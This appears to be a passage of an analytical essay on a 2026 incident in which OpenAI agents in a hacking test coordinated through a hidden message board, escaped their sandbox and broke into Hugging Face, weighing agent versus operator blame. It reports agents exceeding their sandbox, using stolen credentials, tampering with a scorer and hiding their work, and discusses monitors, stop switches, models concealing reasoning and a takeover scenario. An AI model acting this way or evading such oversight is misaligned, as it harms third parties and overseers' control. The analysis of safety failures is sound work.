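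Cotra is measuring from a low baseline, since in the typical earlier case a single agent altered a test or opened an answer file. In July more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual members, and tried to hide what they had done. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research similarly told Axios that earlier cheating was like students looking at an answer sheet, while this was like a whole class plotting to break into the teacher's office. Cotra sees a jump in scale, cooperation, the ambition and time span of the agents' goals, and deceptiveness. She argues that after another such jump, agents might try hard to keep a secret operation running inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this within about six months. That estimate does not cover the takeover that could follow, in which the agents draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and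 take over more of its work as staff delegate it. Governments and armies that relied on the company's systems would then be relying on the agents.

"Half way" is the weakest part of this, because nobody knows how many steps there are in total or whether the hardest ones come last. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's own machines, where the company could switch them off. This counts against a scenario in which AI escapes onto the internet, but less so against Cotra's, which begins inside the company and needs no escape.

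Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, answers Cotra and others with an analogy. If engineers crash-tested cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, many dummies would be destroyed, but it would be silly to conclude that cars are inherently unsafe. The analogy is a fair reason not to treat the incident as a forecast for ordinary users. But a crash test is contained, and this incident harmed a third party. Cotra is also worried about what happens inside AI companies, where developers run models without safeguards.

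A better objection is that the agents lacked a lasting purpose. Before Cotra wrote, the commenter on Redwood Research's blog had argued that the public evidence shows extreme pursuit of a goal during one evaluation, but doesn't establish a persistent objective independent of context or a durable drive for power. Agents would need a lasting purpose to continue a secret operation after every test had ended. Reward-seeking could conceivably be that purpose, since a system that seeks high scores has a reason to control whatever assigns them, and the agents did try to interfere with a scorer. But running a company goes far beyond that, and no experiment has tested whether reward-seeking would lead agents to attempt it. Cotra acknowledges that the agents hardly tried to be stealthy, but thinks they easily could have done so if they had needed to fool people rather than a program. She may be right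 about what they could do, but her forecast also depends on what aims they would have.

### Whether a trained aim is the agent's own

Catalini's point about training doesn't by itself settle the dispute in the critics' favour. Even if OpenAI's rewards produced the agents' interest in scores, the aim could still be the agents' own, since people don't choose the genes and upbringing that give them their aims either. Frankfurt held that how people came by their desires is irrelevant, provided they identify with them. Other philosophers think the history matters. Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists manipulating a man's brain so that he calmly reasons his way to a murder and endorses it. Many people hesitate to blame him and are inclined to blame the neuroscientists instead.

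That hesitation is about blame. Wherever the aims came from, the victim is still dead, and Hugging Face's servers were just as open to the agents. In judging danger, the origin of the aims matters mainly because it suggests that the behaviour is likely to recur wherever developers train on similar rewards, and that changing those rewards might help.

The origin of the agents' aims is a reason to blame the developer, but a less direct one than in Pereboom's story, because the neuroscientists wanted a murder and OpenAI didn't want a break-in. A closer parallel is the American bank Wells Fargo, which regulators fined in 2016 after branch staff opened large numbers of accounts that customers never asked for. The staff knew the accounts were fake and had aims of their own, such as keeping their jobs, but they were under pressure from sales targets that the bank had set.

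## The case that operators failed

Wells Fargo could have checked the new accounts or lowered its sales targets, whatever its branch staff wanted. The case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in has the same form:

1. OpenAI had warnings before the attack.
2. Safeguards existed that would have prevented the agents' behaviour or caught it in time.
3. OpenAI could have used those safeguards on these tests.
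4. The cause that matters is therefore that it did not.

Someone who thinks the agents had their own aims can accept the first three steps, because only the last one ranks the causes. The argument applies to other operators too, but OpenAI has published the most about what it left out, so its case is the easiest to test.

### Which warnings count

OpenAI's timeline makes the warnings look more numerous than they were, because it includes traces in logs, which could only warn someone who read them. The earliest is from 20 April, when an agent first left a stray file in the package store. The most striking is from 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, when agents in an unrelated run found six Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository and run a small program on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this incident to the break-in,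 and does not say that anyone noticed it at the time.

People saw fewer things: the message board and forbidden internet access in May, the network scan in June, and the compromised store on 5 July. Another warning came from a different part of the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which some staff had been trying out. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often looked for a way round them. OpenAI withdrew it, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It restored limited access several weeks before 20 July. One part of OpenAI treated a sandbox escape as a reason to stop, probably within weeks of the on-call staff's advice that the ExploitGym run could continue.

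The general danger was also familiar. OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside AI companies, which METR covers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

The usual defence is that all this looks obvious only in hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The on-call staff in June did not know what would happen, and they might have taken a network scan by agents in a hacking test for a normal part of the test. OpenAI has not published how many such alerts its tools raise or how many prove harmless, so outsiders can't tell how much this one stood out.

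The defence is much weaker for July. By 5 July responders knew that agents in a test had gained lasting administrator control of a machine outside their sandbox. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found, and the next runs began less than two days after the rebuilt store came online. The agents then got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Responders could hardly have patched that flaw, but they could still have suspected that agents which had broken into the store once would try again.

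### What OpenAI's own tests found

After the incident, OpenAI tested some of its product safeguards on the same kind of exercise. The results below come from the company, and outsiders have not repeated the tests.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI found afterwards | Would it have interfered with the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on dangerous hacking | They would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe | Yes, by blocking it |
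| Product instructions and tooling | Attacks on infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold (preliminary) | Possibly, by lowering scores |
| Automatic reviewer | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions (preliminary) | Only if it also blocked permitted hacking |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | No |

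OpenAI got the hundredfold figure by comparing its product set-up with the short, generic instructions it normally gives research models in tests. It credits the drop to ChatGPT's tooling in one passage and to the tooling of Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it is unclear whether it ran one experiment or two. It does not give the underlying rates or the number of runs.

A hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the roughly 700 attackers. The number could be even lower, because many agents joined only after finding others already at work. But it took only one agent to start the main message board and one to find the Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI doesn't say whether the models in its later test could contact one another, which would matter a good deal to this estimate.

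The automatic reviewer is a second model that checks any action needing special permission before the agent carries it out, then either blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran it on a set of transcripts from the incident, and in each one it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This result is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that flagged every action in a hacking test would also catch all the dangerous ones but would be unusable. An unattended test also has no user to ask, so a flag helps only if it blocks the action or reaches somebody who will act on it.

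Chain-of-thought monitoring is the most convincing of the four because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI's descriptions of the monitoring it did have differ slightly. The technical report describes a focus on staff use of coding agents rather than on research runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eight days earlier, adds the training of its most advanced models. Both descriptions leave gaps, and the earlier post states that monitoring didn't cover every run in which models used tools.

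The claim that today's monitor would have alerted staff more than a day ahead is plausible, but this incident is a favorable test because OpenAI expanded the monitor afterward, knowing what it needed to catch. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's builders had never seen.

OpenAI could also have handled the exercises differently. It says the 198 unsolved ones, which made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, were a significant factor in the agents' search for a way out. Deleting them could have made the next jump in ability harder to detect, since an exercise that no model can solve yet may be the one that reveals it. But OpenAI could have kept them and ended a run once an agent had concluded, with reasons, that its exercise was impossible. The agent that founded the main board had reached that conclusion before it posted its first request for ideas.

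### Whether OpenAI could have used them

The filters are a poor example for the critics because they are meant to stop a model from hacking, so a test of how well it can hack has to run without them. The critics have a stronger case on monitoring, which observes the agents without affecting their scores.

Operators also did not have to invent monitoring, since OpenAI was already using the long-running model's session monitor internally. In a replay of a small set of earlier failures, this monitor and the other new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The monitor's first version interrupted people too often, but interruptions during testing do no harm.

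Cost is a more serious obstacle. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the runs it watches, so a test that costs $1 million to run would cost about $200,000 to monitor. Closer reading can cost far more. METR estimates that its investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of credits, or about $300 for each of some 1,300 transcripts, although part of that went to experiments. No company would read tens of thousands of transcripts that closely as they came in, so OpenAI's new system runs cheap detectors first and closely examines only what they flag.

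Before July, OpenAI put its monitoring where it thought the risk was highest, in work that combined strong models with access to sensitive systems and networks. A sealed test must have looked safer. The company seems to have gone without monitoring partly because it trusted the sandbox, just as it went without the filters. If a sandbox, a monitor and a reviewer each miss one escape attempt in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the operator relies on the sandbox alone, one in ten gets through. OpenAI has since drawn much the same lesson, that controls must overlap and not depend on one another.

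Competition is a partial excuse. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The changes it made after the incident included a two-week pause in some training, and it says the cost and delay to its research were great. These pressures help explain why no company volunteered to spend an extra fifth on monitoring. They explain less about the restart on 7 July, when waiting another week would have delayed one set of tests by a week.

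The UK's AI Security Institute also weakens the excuse of commercial competition, since it has no product or commercial rivals and apparently fell into the same habit. Giving agents open internet access was standard practice in its hacking tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute has since dropped the practice.

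### Why people see a signal and carry on

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. These systems are *complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and staff can't easily see, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent. He was arguing against the habit of blaming "operator error", meaning mistakes by the staff at the controls, not by the company that owned the plant.

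OpenAI's test environment was certainly complex. It combined unsolvable exercises, models trained to persist, and a scoring check that the agents wrongly inferred from a published paper. OpenAI ran its own copy of the package store partly as a safety measure, so that sandboxes would not have to contact public software sites directly. The agents used that copy both to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes. Perrow had warned that a safety device adds one more part that can interact with the others.

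But the environment was not tightly coupled. A reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, whereas OpenAI could have stopped a test at any moment without physical danger, and it had days to do so. Perrow's theory therefore excuses OpenAI less than it first seems to. It fits the later stages better, when the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS, by contrast, was very tightly coupled but not complex.

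In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people get used to warnings. The book is about the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights since 1981, though the design allowed for no such damage. Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers analysed the damage and expanded what they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, most of the people involved were following the rules, and they were not knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

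Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Cheating by models is a routine problem there, and the company writes that it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen. A team used to patching could have seen the June scan and the July compromise as two more bugs, and the rebuilt store as a success. However, OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind the June advice, so it is unclear whether staff had come to see such incidents as normal. The company also did the opposite with its long-running model by withdrawing it.

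Another of Vaughan's ideas has better evidence. This is *structural secrecy*, in which dividing up work can keep information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI's leaders responded in July without knowing about a message board that other staff had seen twice. OpenAI now writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer would have seen the store as a compromised server, while an alignment researcher would have been more interested in why agents were using it to ask one another for help.

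Perrow later objected that Vaughan had emphasized culture when she should have emphasized power. He argued that managers under pressure to launch had overruled engineers who advised against it. The same disagreement could arise over OpenAI, and settling it would require records of who wanted the tests running again on 7 July and whether anyone argued for waiting.

### What OpenAI has changed

The best-known of OpenAI's new measures is a central stop switch. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that is connected to every research job in which a model produces output and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

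The switch gives operators more power to intervene, but that was not what OpenAI mainly lacked in July. Nearly 259 hours passed between the founding of the message board and the first attempts to stop the runs, and only about five and a half of those hours came after the alert. Stopping the runs as soon as the alert came would have shortened that period by only roughly 2%. The switch will matter more when agents do their damage in minutes.

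The changes to monitoring deal with the other 98%. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning in more detail. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection.

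OpenAI also changed how staff decide whether to stop. After receiving an alert of the most serious kind, the staff on duty have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, but under the new rule the same uncertainty would be a reason to stop. Work also now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

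The two half-hours and the 35 seconds add up to just over an hour. If the monitor really would have detected the activity more than a day before the break-in, the new system would have easily met the timing condition.

OpenAI has also tried to strengthen its sandboxes. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models test the containment continually, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November. But the containment failed again in September, after the company had announced its first round of changes, when a research model gained limited internet access. This time, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

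The conditions for resuming paused work are less clear. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a search of the literature for conditions that must hold before work resumes. Apart from standards for protecting models against theft, the search found only phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level", which leave "acceptable" undefined. One proposal, by Alaga and Schuett, sets a higher bar for resuming than for stopping, so that a company can't resume after fixing only the fault that triggered the pause. OpenAI seems to have resumed in roughly that way on 7 July.

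Safety cases could fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models can continue. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts they can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour.

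### Whether monitoring will go on working

The critics' argument depends heavily on monitoring. Monitoring worked so well in OpenAI's later tests because the agents wrote down what they were doing, which more capable models may not do.

In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model's admissions would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts, and to anyone reading only the reasoning, the model would have seemed to be improving. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). A model penalised for writing that it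 meant to cheat learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

Developers can avoid penalising what models write in their reasoning, and both Google and OpenAI try to. In that sense, this mistake is another operator failure. But a company has to avoid it in every training run while competing for better results.

A second worry is how much companies can learn from the monitoring they have. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not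 confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. If the models' limited ability keeps the risk low, that protection weakens with each better model.

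People also can't read most of what monitoring produces, so they delegate the reading to AI. METR's investigators had to rely on AI readers they describe as often unreliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem with the company's own records. The AI-run search behind its July disclosure missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been online by mistake. Staff came across them in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January.

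Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so this one probably catches more than half. But a search that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

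Better containment may not make up for weaker monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, a category that includes sandboxes, without a person guiding each step. Detectors that look at a model's internal activity may keep working for longer because they don't depend on what the model writes, but OpenAI has not published evidence of how well they would work on a model that hides its reasoning. The company evidently thinks that people could lose the ability to monitor models, since it wants the first safety check shared between developers to cover how well people can monitor a model, though it has not yet proposed a pass mark.

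This objection does not excuse OpenAI's conduct in July, when the agents' reasoning was plain to read and no monitor was checking it. But if monitoring fails in the future, a careful operator could do everything critics now ask and still have a break-in.

Some critics would answer that a company shouldn't run a model it can't monitor, so the operator would still have failed. They may be right, but this makes the argument much less informative, because every operator could have left its machine switched off. All accidents would then count as operator failures, even those nobody could have foreseen. To separate careless operators from unlucky ones, the critics have to say what precautions an operator should take.

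### Two causes, and what was owed

Whether the last step of the argument follows from the others depends on the same question. If OpenAI had run the July tests exactly as it did, but all the agents had behaved like the few that refused to take part, there would have been no break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own tests indicate that, even with the agents unchanged, its current monitoring would also have prevented the break-in, provided staff had acted on the alerts. If those tests are right, the break-in required both the agents' behaviour and the missing safeguards.

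In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described how people pick out one cause from many. After a house fire, people don't name oxygen as the cause, although the house could not have burned without it. But if a fire broke out in a factory that takes special care to keep oxygen out, they would name an oxygen leak as the cause. Both fires need oxygen, but people expect to find it only in the house.

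Whether we call an omission a cause depends even more on expectations. If flowers die because nobody watered them, we say the gardener's neglect killed them, not the neighbours', because watering them was the gardener's job. Similarly, OpenAI's lack of a monitor counts as *the* cause of the break-in only if monitoring was OpenAI's job.

OpenAI's own written rules may not have required it to monitor the July agents. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the "Critical" level of ability, and OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at that level on 1 September. Yet the July agents had, between them, found unknown flaws and broken into a well-protected company without human guidance, which is close to OpenAI's description of the level. Industry practice was no stricter, since Anthropic had also left monitoring off in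 its hacking tests.

OpenAI set a higher standard than its written framework when it decided, in the case of its long-running model, that a model which escaped its sandbox should not run again without a monitor that could pause it. By that standard, the omission on 7 July departed from what OpenAI already knew to do, and it is natural to call it the cause. If the written framework is the standard instead, the omission was ordinary practice and the agents' behaviour stands out. What a court would require is a separate question, which a company can't settle by writing lenient rules for itself.

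## Whether the word "rogue" shifts blame from companies

If people pick out as the cause whatever they didn't expect, a company can gain or lose from how others describe an accident. "A rogue AI attacked Hugging Face" makes the agents the surprising part of the story. "OpenAI ran a hacking test without monitoring it" puts the surprise in the company's conduct. Critics of the first sentence argue roughly as follows:

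1. "Rogue" and "loss of control" present the AI as the one that acted.
2. People who see an AI as the actor blame its maker less.
3. So this language protects companies.

This worry predates the incidents. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, warned that people may shift responsibility from developers onto a system that seems to have intentions, and called this "agency washing". An academic review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), adds that companies could exploit this shift by blaming failures on their AI "agent", though it presents this as an extreme possibility and does not say it has happened.

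The first premise fits "rogue" better than "loss of control". A driver who loses control of a car usually gets the blame, and "OpenAI lost control of its agents" has OpenAI as its subject. "Rogue" separates the wrongdoer from the institution, as in "rogue trader", but that hasn't always protected the institution. In 2012, the British regulator fined the Swiss bank UBS £29.7 million for weak controls after its trader Kweku Adoboli lost about $2.3 billion.

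### What the critics say happened

The most powerful critic is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, an interviewer asked what his agency could do about the hacked Australian health portal. Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* that Ferguson said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that in many cases where companies said agents had broken loose, the audit trails later showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared this to a joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does. He said "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. In *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan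 takes him to mean that companies use human-like language to shield themselves from liability.

Ferguson doesn't say in these remarks which audit trails he means, and the published record contradicts him on the best-known cases. OpenAI had asked the agent that hacked the Medicare portal to research medical spending. OpenAI did tell the Hugging Face agents to hack a target server, but only that server and only by one method, and METR's Ajeya Cotra describes the agents as "intended to be isolated from one another".

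Ferguson could mean only that somebody had given every agent a task. That is true, but an employee who commits fraud to meet a sales target was also given a task.

Higgins objects that "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something prohibited. The claim that OpenAI hadn't prohibited the hacking applies only to the agents that reached government websites, not to Hugging Face, where OpenAI had a written rule and a sandbox. Higgins also infers from the missing ban that OpenAI wanted to see whether the agents would hack. But carelessness or misjudgement, as in the UK AI Security Institute's test, would explain a missing ban just as well.

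Higgins's point about how companies write is better supported. On 25 September OpenAI announced details of "how AI agents in our research environment sent training and evaluation data" to outside services. In 53 cases, the data included images that people had uploaded. OpenAI's sentence describes the agents as sending the data but doesn't mention who gave them access to users' images.

The technology writer Glyn Moody makes the complaint most plainly in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calling the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures more important issues. But Moody finds it hard to avoid such language. He writes that agents evaded containment in three major incidents, but one of them is the British test, in which the agents had nothing to escape from. He also finds it worrying that agents on the German wiki impersonated people.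 According to the researchers he quotes, the agents made an account whose name looked the same as an administrator's, with one Latin letter swapped for a Cyrillic one. That is hard to report without making the agents the subject of the sentence.

The main complaint holds despite these mistakes, because a company can be responsible for harm it never ordered. The companies trained the agents, gave them access, and left the tests unmonitored. The same applies to the deletion at PocketOS, which most headlines called an AI gone rogue, according to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. The agent wrote a "confession" listing the principles it had violated. But people had left the credential it used in an unrelated file, set up the cloud platform to delete data without asking for confirmation, and stored the backups close enough to the data to be lost with it.

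### Whether people blame the company less

The second premise is a claim about psychology, and several researchers have tested it. The simplest test changes only the wording of a story. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. About half read a version in which the AI tried to help and made an error, while the others read about a company's product that generated a bad recommendation.

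Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave the AI a name and hobbies in one version of each story. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, compared a case in which a user told the AI to hack bank accounts with one in which the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose hacking by itself.

| Experiment | Scale | Company's blame, AI more like an actor | Company's blame, AI more like a tool |
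|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Almor, 122 people | Rating out of 100 | 72 | 69 |
| Joo, second study, 163 people | Rating out of 7 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Joo, third study, 101 people | Share of 100% | 23% | 29% |
| Carro and Lagnado, fourth study, 159 people | Rating out of 100 | About 82 | About 78 |

In three of the four comparisons, the company got slightly more blame when the AI seemed more like an actor, but none of those differences is statistically reliable. The company got less blame in the fourth, where shares had to add up to 100%, so any blame for the AI had to come from somebody else. The combined share of the company, its AI team and the programmer fell only from 83% to 79%, and the drop in the company's own share barely passed a lenient, one-sided test.

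Petersen and Almor conclude that the human-like wording reduced the responsibility readers assigned to the company, but this only weakly supports the critics. The result comes from a statistical model that adjusts for each reader's experience with AI, and the unadjusted averages lean slightly the other way.

An AI's autonomy shifts blame mostly away from the user. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, with about 160 people, the AI's blame rose from 47 to 74 out of 100 when it chose the hacking itself, and the user's fell from 87 to 50. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. The developer's figures are harder to compare because it ignored alarming test results in one version and skipped the tests in the other. Participants read about the developer's failings in both versions, but readers of a headline about rogue AI may not learn of any. If such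 headlines protect companies, they may do so more by leaving the company out than by describing the AI in human terms.

In the largest experiment, described in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read several pages of general articles about AI that described it in either human-like or plain terms. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The wording had little or no immediate effect. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. They became gloomier about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but the evidence favoured no change in how responsible they held developers.

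Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing "loss of control" warnings, and its results don't support the critics. But participants read the articles in a single sitting, and the harms they judged were separate from the articles, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. Months of headlines about a real break-in might have a different effect.

The critics' best evidence comes from a study that didn't vary the language. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for an accident among the AI, its user, the company that deployed it and the victim. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

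In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. One juror had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI removed, the juror raised the victim's share to 25% and cut the company's to 30%. The company's share would have been 55% if it had taken on all of the AI's. Much of the movement in other verdicts was rescaling, since the remaining shares have to grow when one party drops out. After allowing for that, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%.

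So a company can benefit when people blame its AI, even in a court that can't assign blame to the AI. But the study doesn't show that words like "rogue" make people blame the AI. Jurors who saw the AI systems they use every day as more human-like were at most slightly more inclined to blame the one in the story. And in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so blame could have shifted only to the victim, or perhaps to the people who had left their credentials in a public dataset.

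### Blame that lands nowhere, or on the wrong person

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a company might not be to blame for what its machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behavior only if they could know and control how it would behave. Nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, so it seems unfair to blame its maker, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*.

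Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible depends on how people choose to design machines and assign duties, not on the technology. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices for holding people responsible have always been flexible and can cope with AI too. Maximilian Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility, in which so many people might be responsible that it is hard to settle on one.

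The Hugging Face case leaves little room for a gap in responsibility. OpenAI could hardly have predicted that its agents would trade stolen credentials on a message board hidden in a package store, but it restarted the tests in July knowing that agents had already taken over the store. Someone who launches a system they know they can't predict is responsible for launching it, just as a driver too drunk to steer is responsible for getting into the car.

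Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this as the *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its maker. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

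Seeing an AI as a mere tool may make this worse. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 1,801 people. Participants judged a harmful mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank, without learning which member had caused it. They rated the human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves in that role. The data support the researchers' explanation that people see the AI as less free to act, and so place more responsibility on the human.

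At OpenAI, the on-call staff who advised in June that the run could continue are the most exposed to blame, because their decision is the easiest to single out. There is no sign that they chose the impossible exercises, the sandbox or the lack of monitoring.

Ferguson's hammer comparison has a similar weakness, because it places responsibility on a tool's user, not its maker. That doesn't matter when OpenAI is both. In the PocketOS case, however, it would make PocketOS responsible and leave out the companies that supplied the model, the coding agent and the cloud platform. Ferguson's record suggests that he might accept this. Brinsa recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC case against an AI writing service, on the grounds that a provider isn't liable merely because customers could use its product to deceive. Developers can therefore also use the word "tool" to avoid blame when someone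 else runs their model.

### What the language of agency costs, and what refusing it costs

A company that says it can't control its product is making a damaging admission, because it gives regulators a reason to impose outside control and gives anyone the product later harms evidence that the company knew about the danger. If "rogue" was meant to deflect blame, it didn't work on Ferguson, whose agency was formally investigating OpenAI and Anthropic within days of the Austin event.

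Avoiding words like "rogue" can also mislead. Higgins quotes a social media user who described the incidents as botnets scanning for weaknesses "by design", something that has existed for decades. An ordinary botnet attacks what its owner has set it to attack, but there is no record of anyone at OpenAI picking the Medicare portal as a target or writing code to attack it. Someone who treats the agent as ordinary hacking software will look for the person who chose the target and miss the training that made the agent likely to treat a blocked request as an obstacle.

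That mistake could help the company. If guilt depends on an instruction, as in Ferguson's account, investigators will search the audit trail for an order to hack the portal. When they don't find one, the company can say that nobody told the tool to do it. Critics would have a stronger case against OpenAI if they first admitted that the agent did something nobody asked for, and then asked why the company had trained it that way, connected it to the internet and noticed the breach so late.

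Reporters can state in one sentence both what the agents did and what OpenAI failed to do: "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was not properly monitoring."

### Whether the warnings are marketing

A more cynical criticism is that executives talk about losing control because it makes their products sound very capable, and investors may want a share in a product that could take over the internet. Ferguson has hinted at a different motive, which is that large companies want rules that would hold back their competitors. Ten days before Austin, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and named no company, but Amodei had just asked for rivals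 to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace.

The way the incidents became public doesn't fit the sales theory well. A company that thought break-ins were good publicity would presumably have announced them, but outsiders were the first to disclose the Hugging Face and wiki episodes, and OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. This is good evidence that the incidents weren't stunts. It is weaker evidence that the warnings weren't a sales pitch, since an executive embarrassed by a break-in could still use it to sell months later.

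Companies may have a selfish reason to exaggerate the danger, but that wouldn't make their warnings false. Readers can check the warnings against sources with less to gain, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or METR, which took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation.

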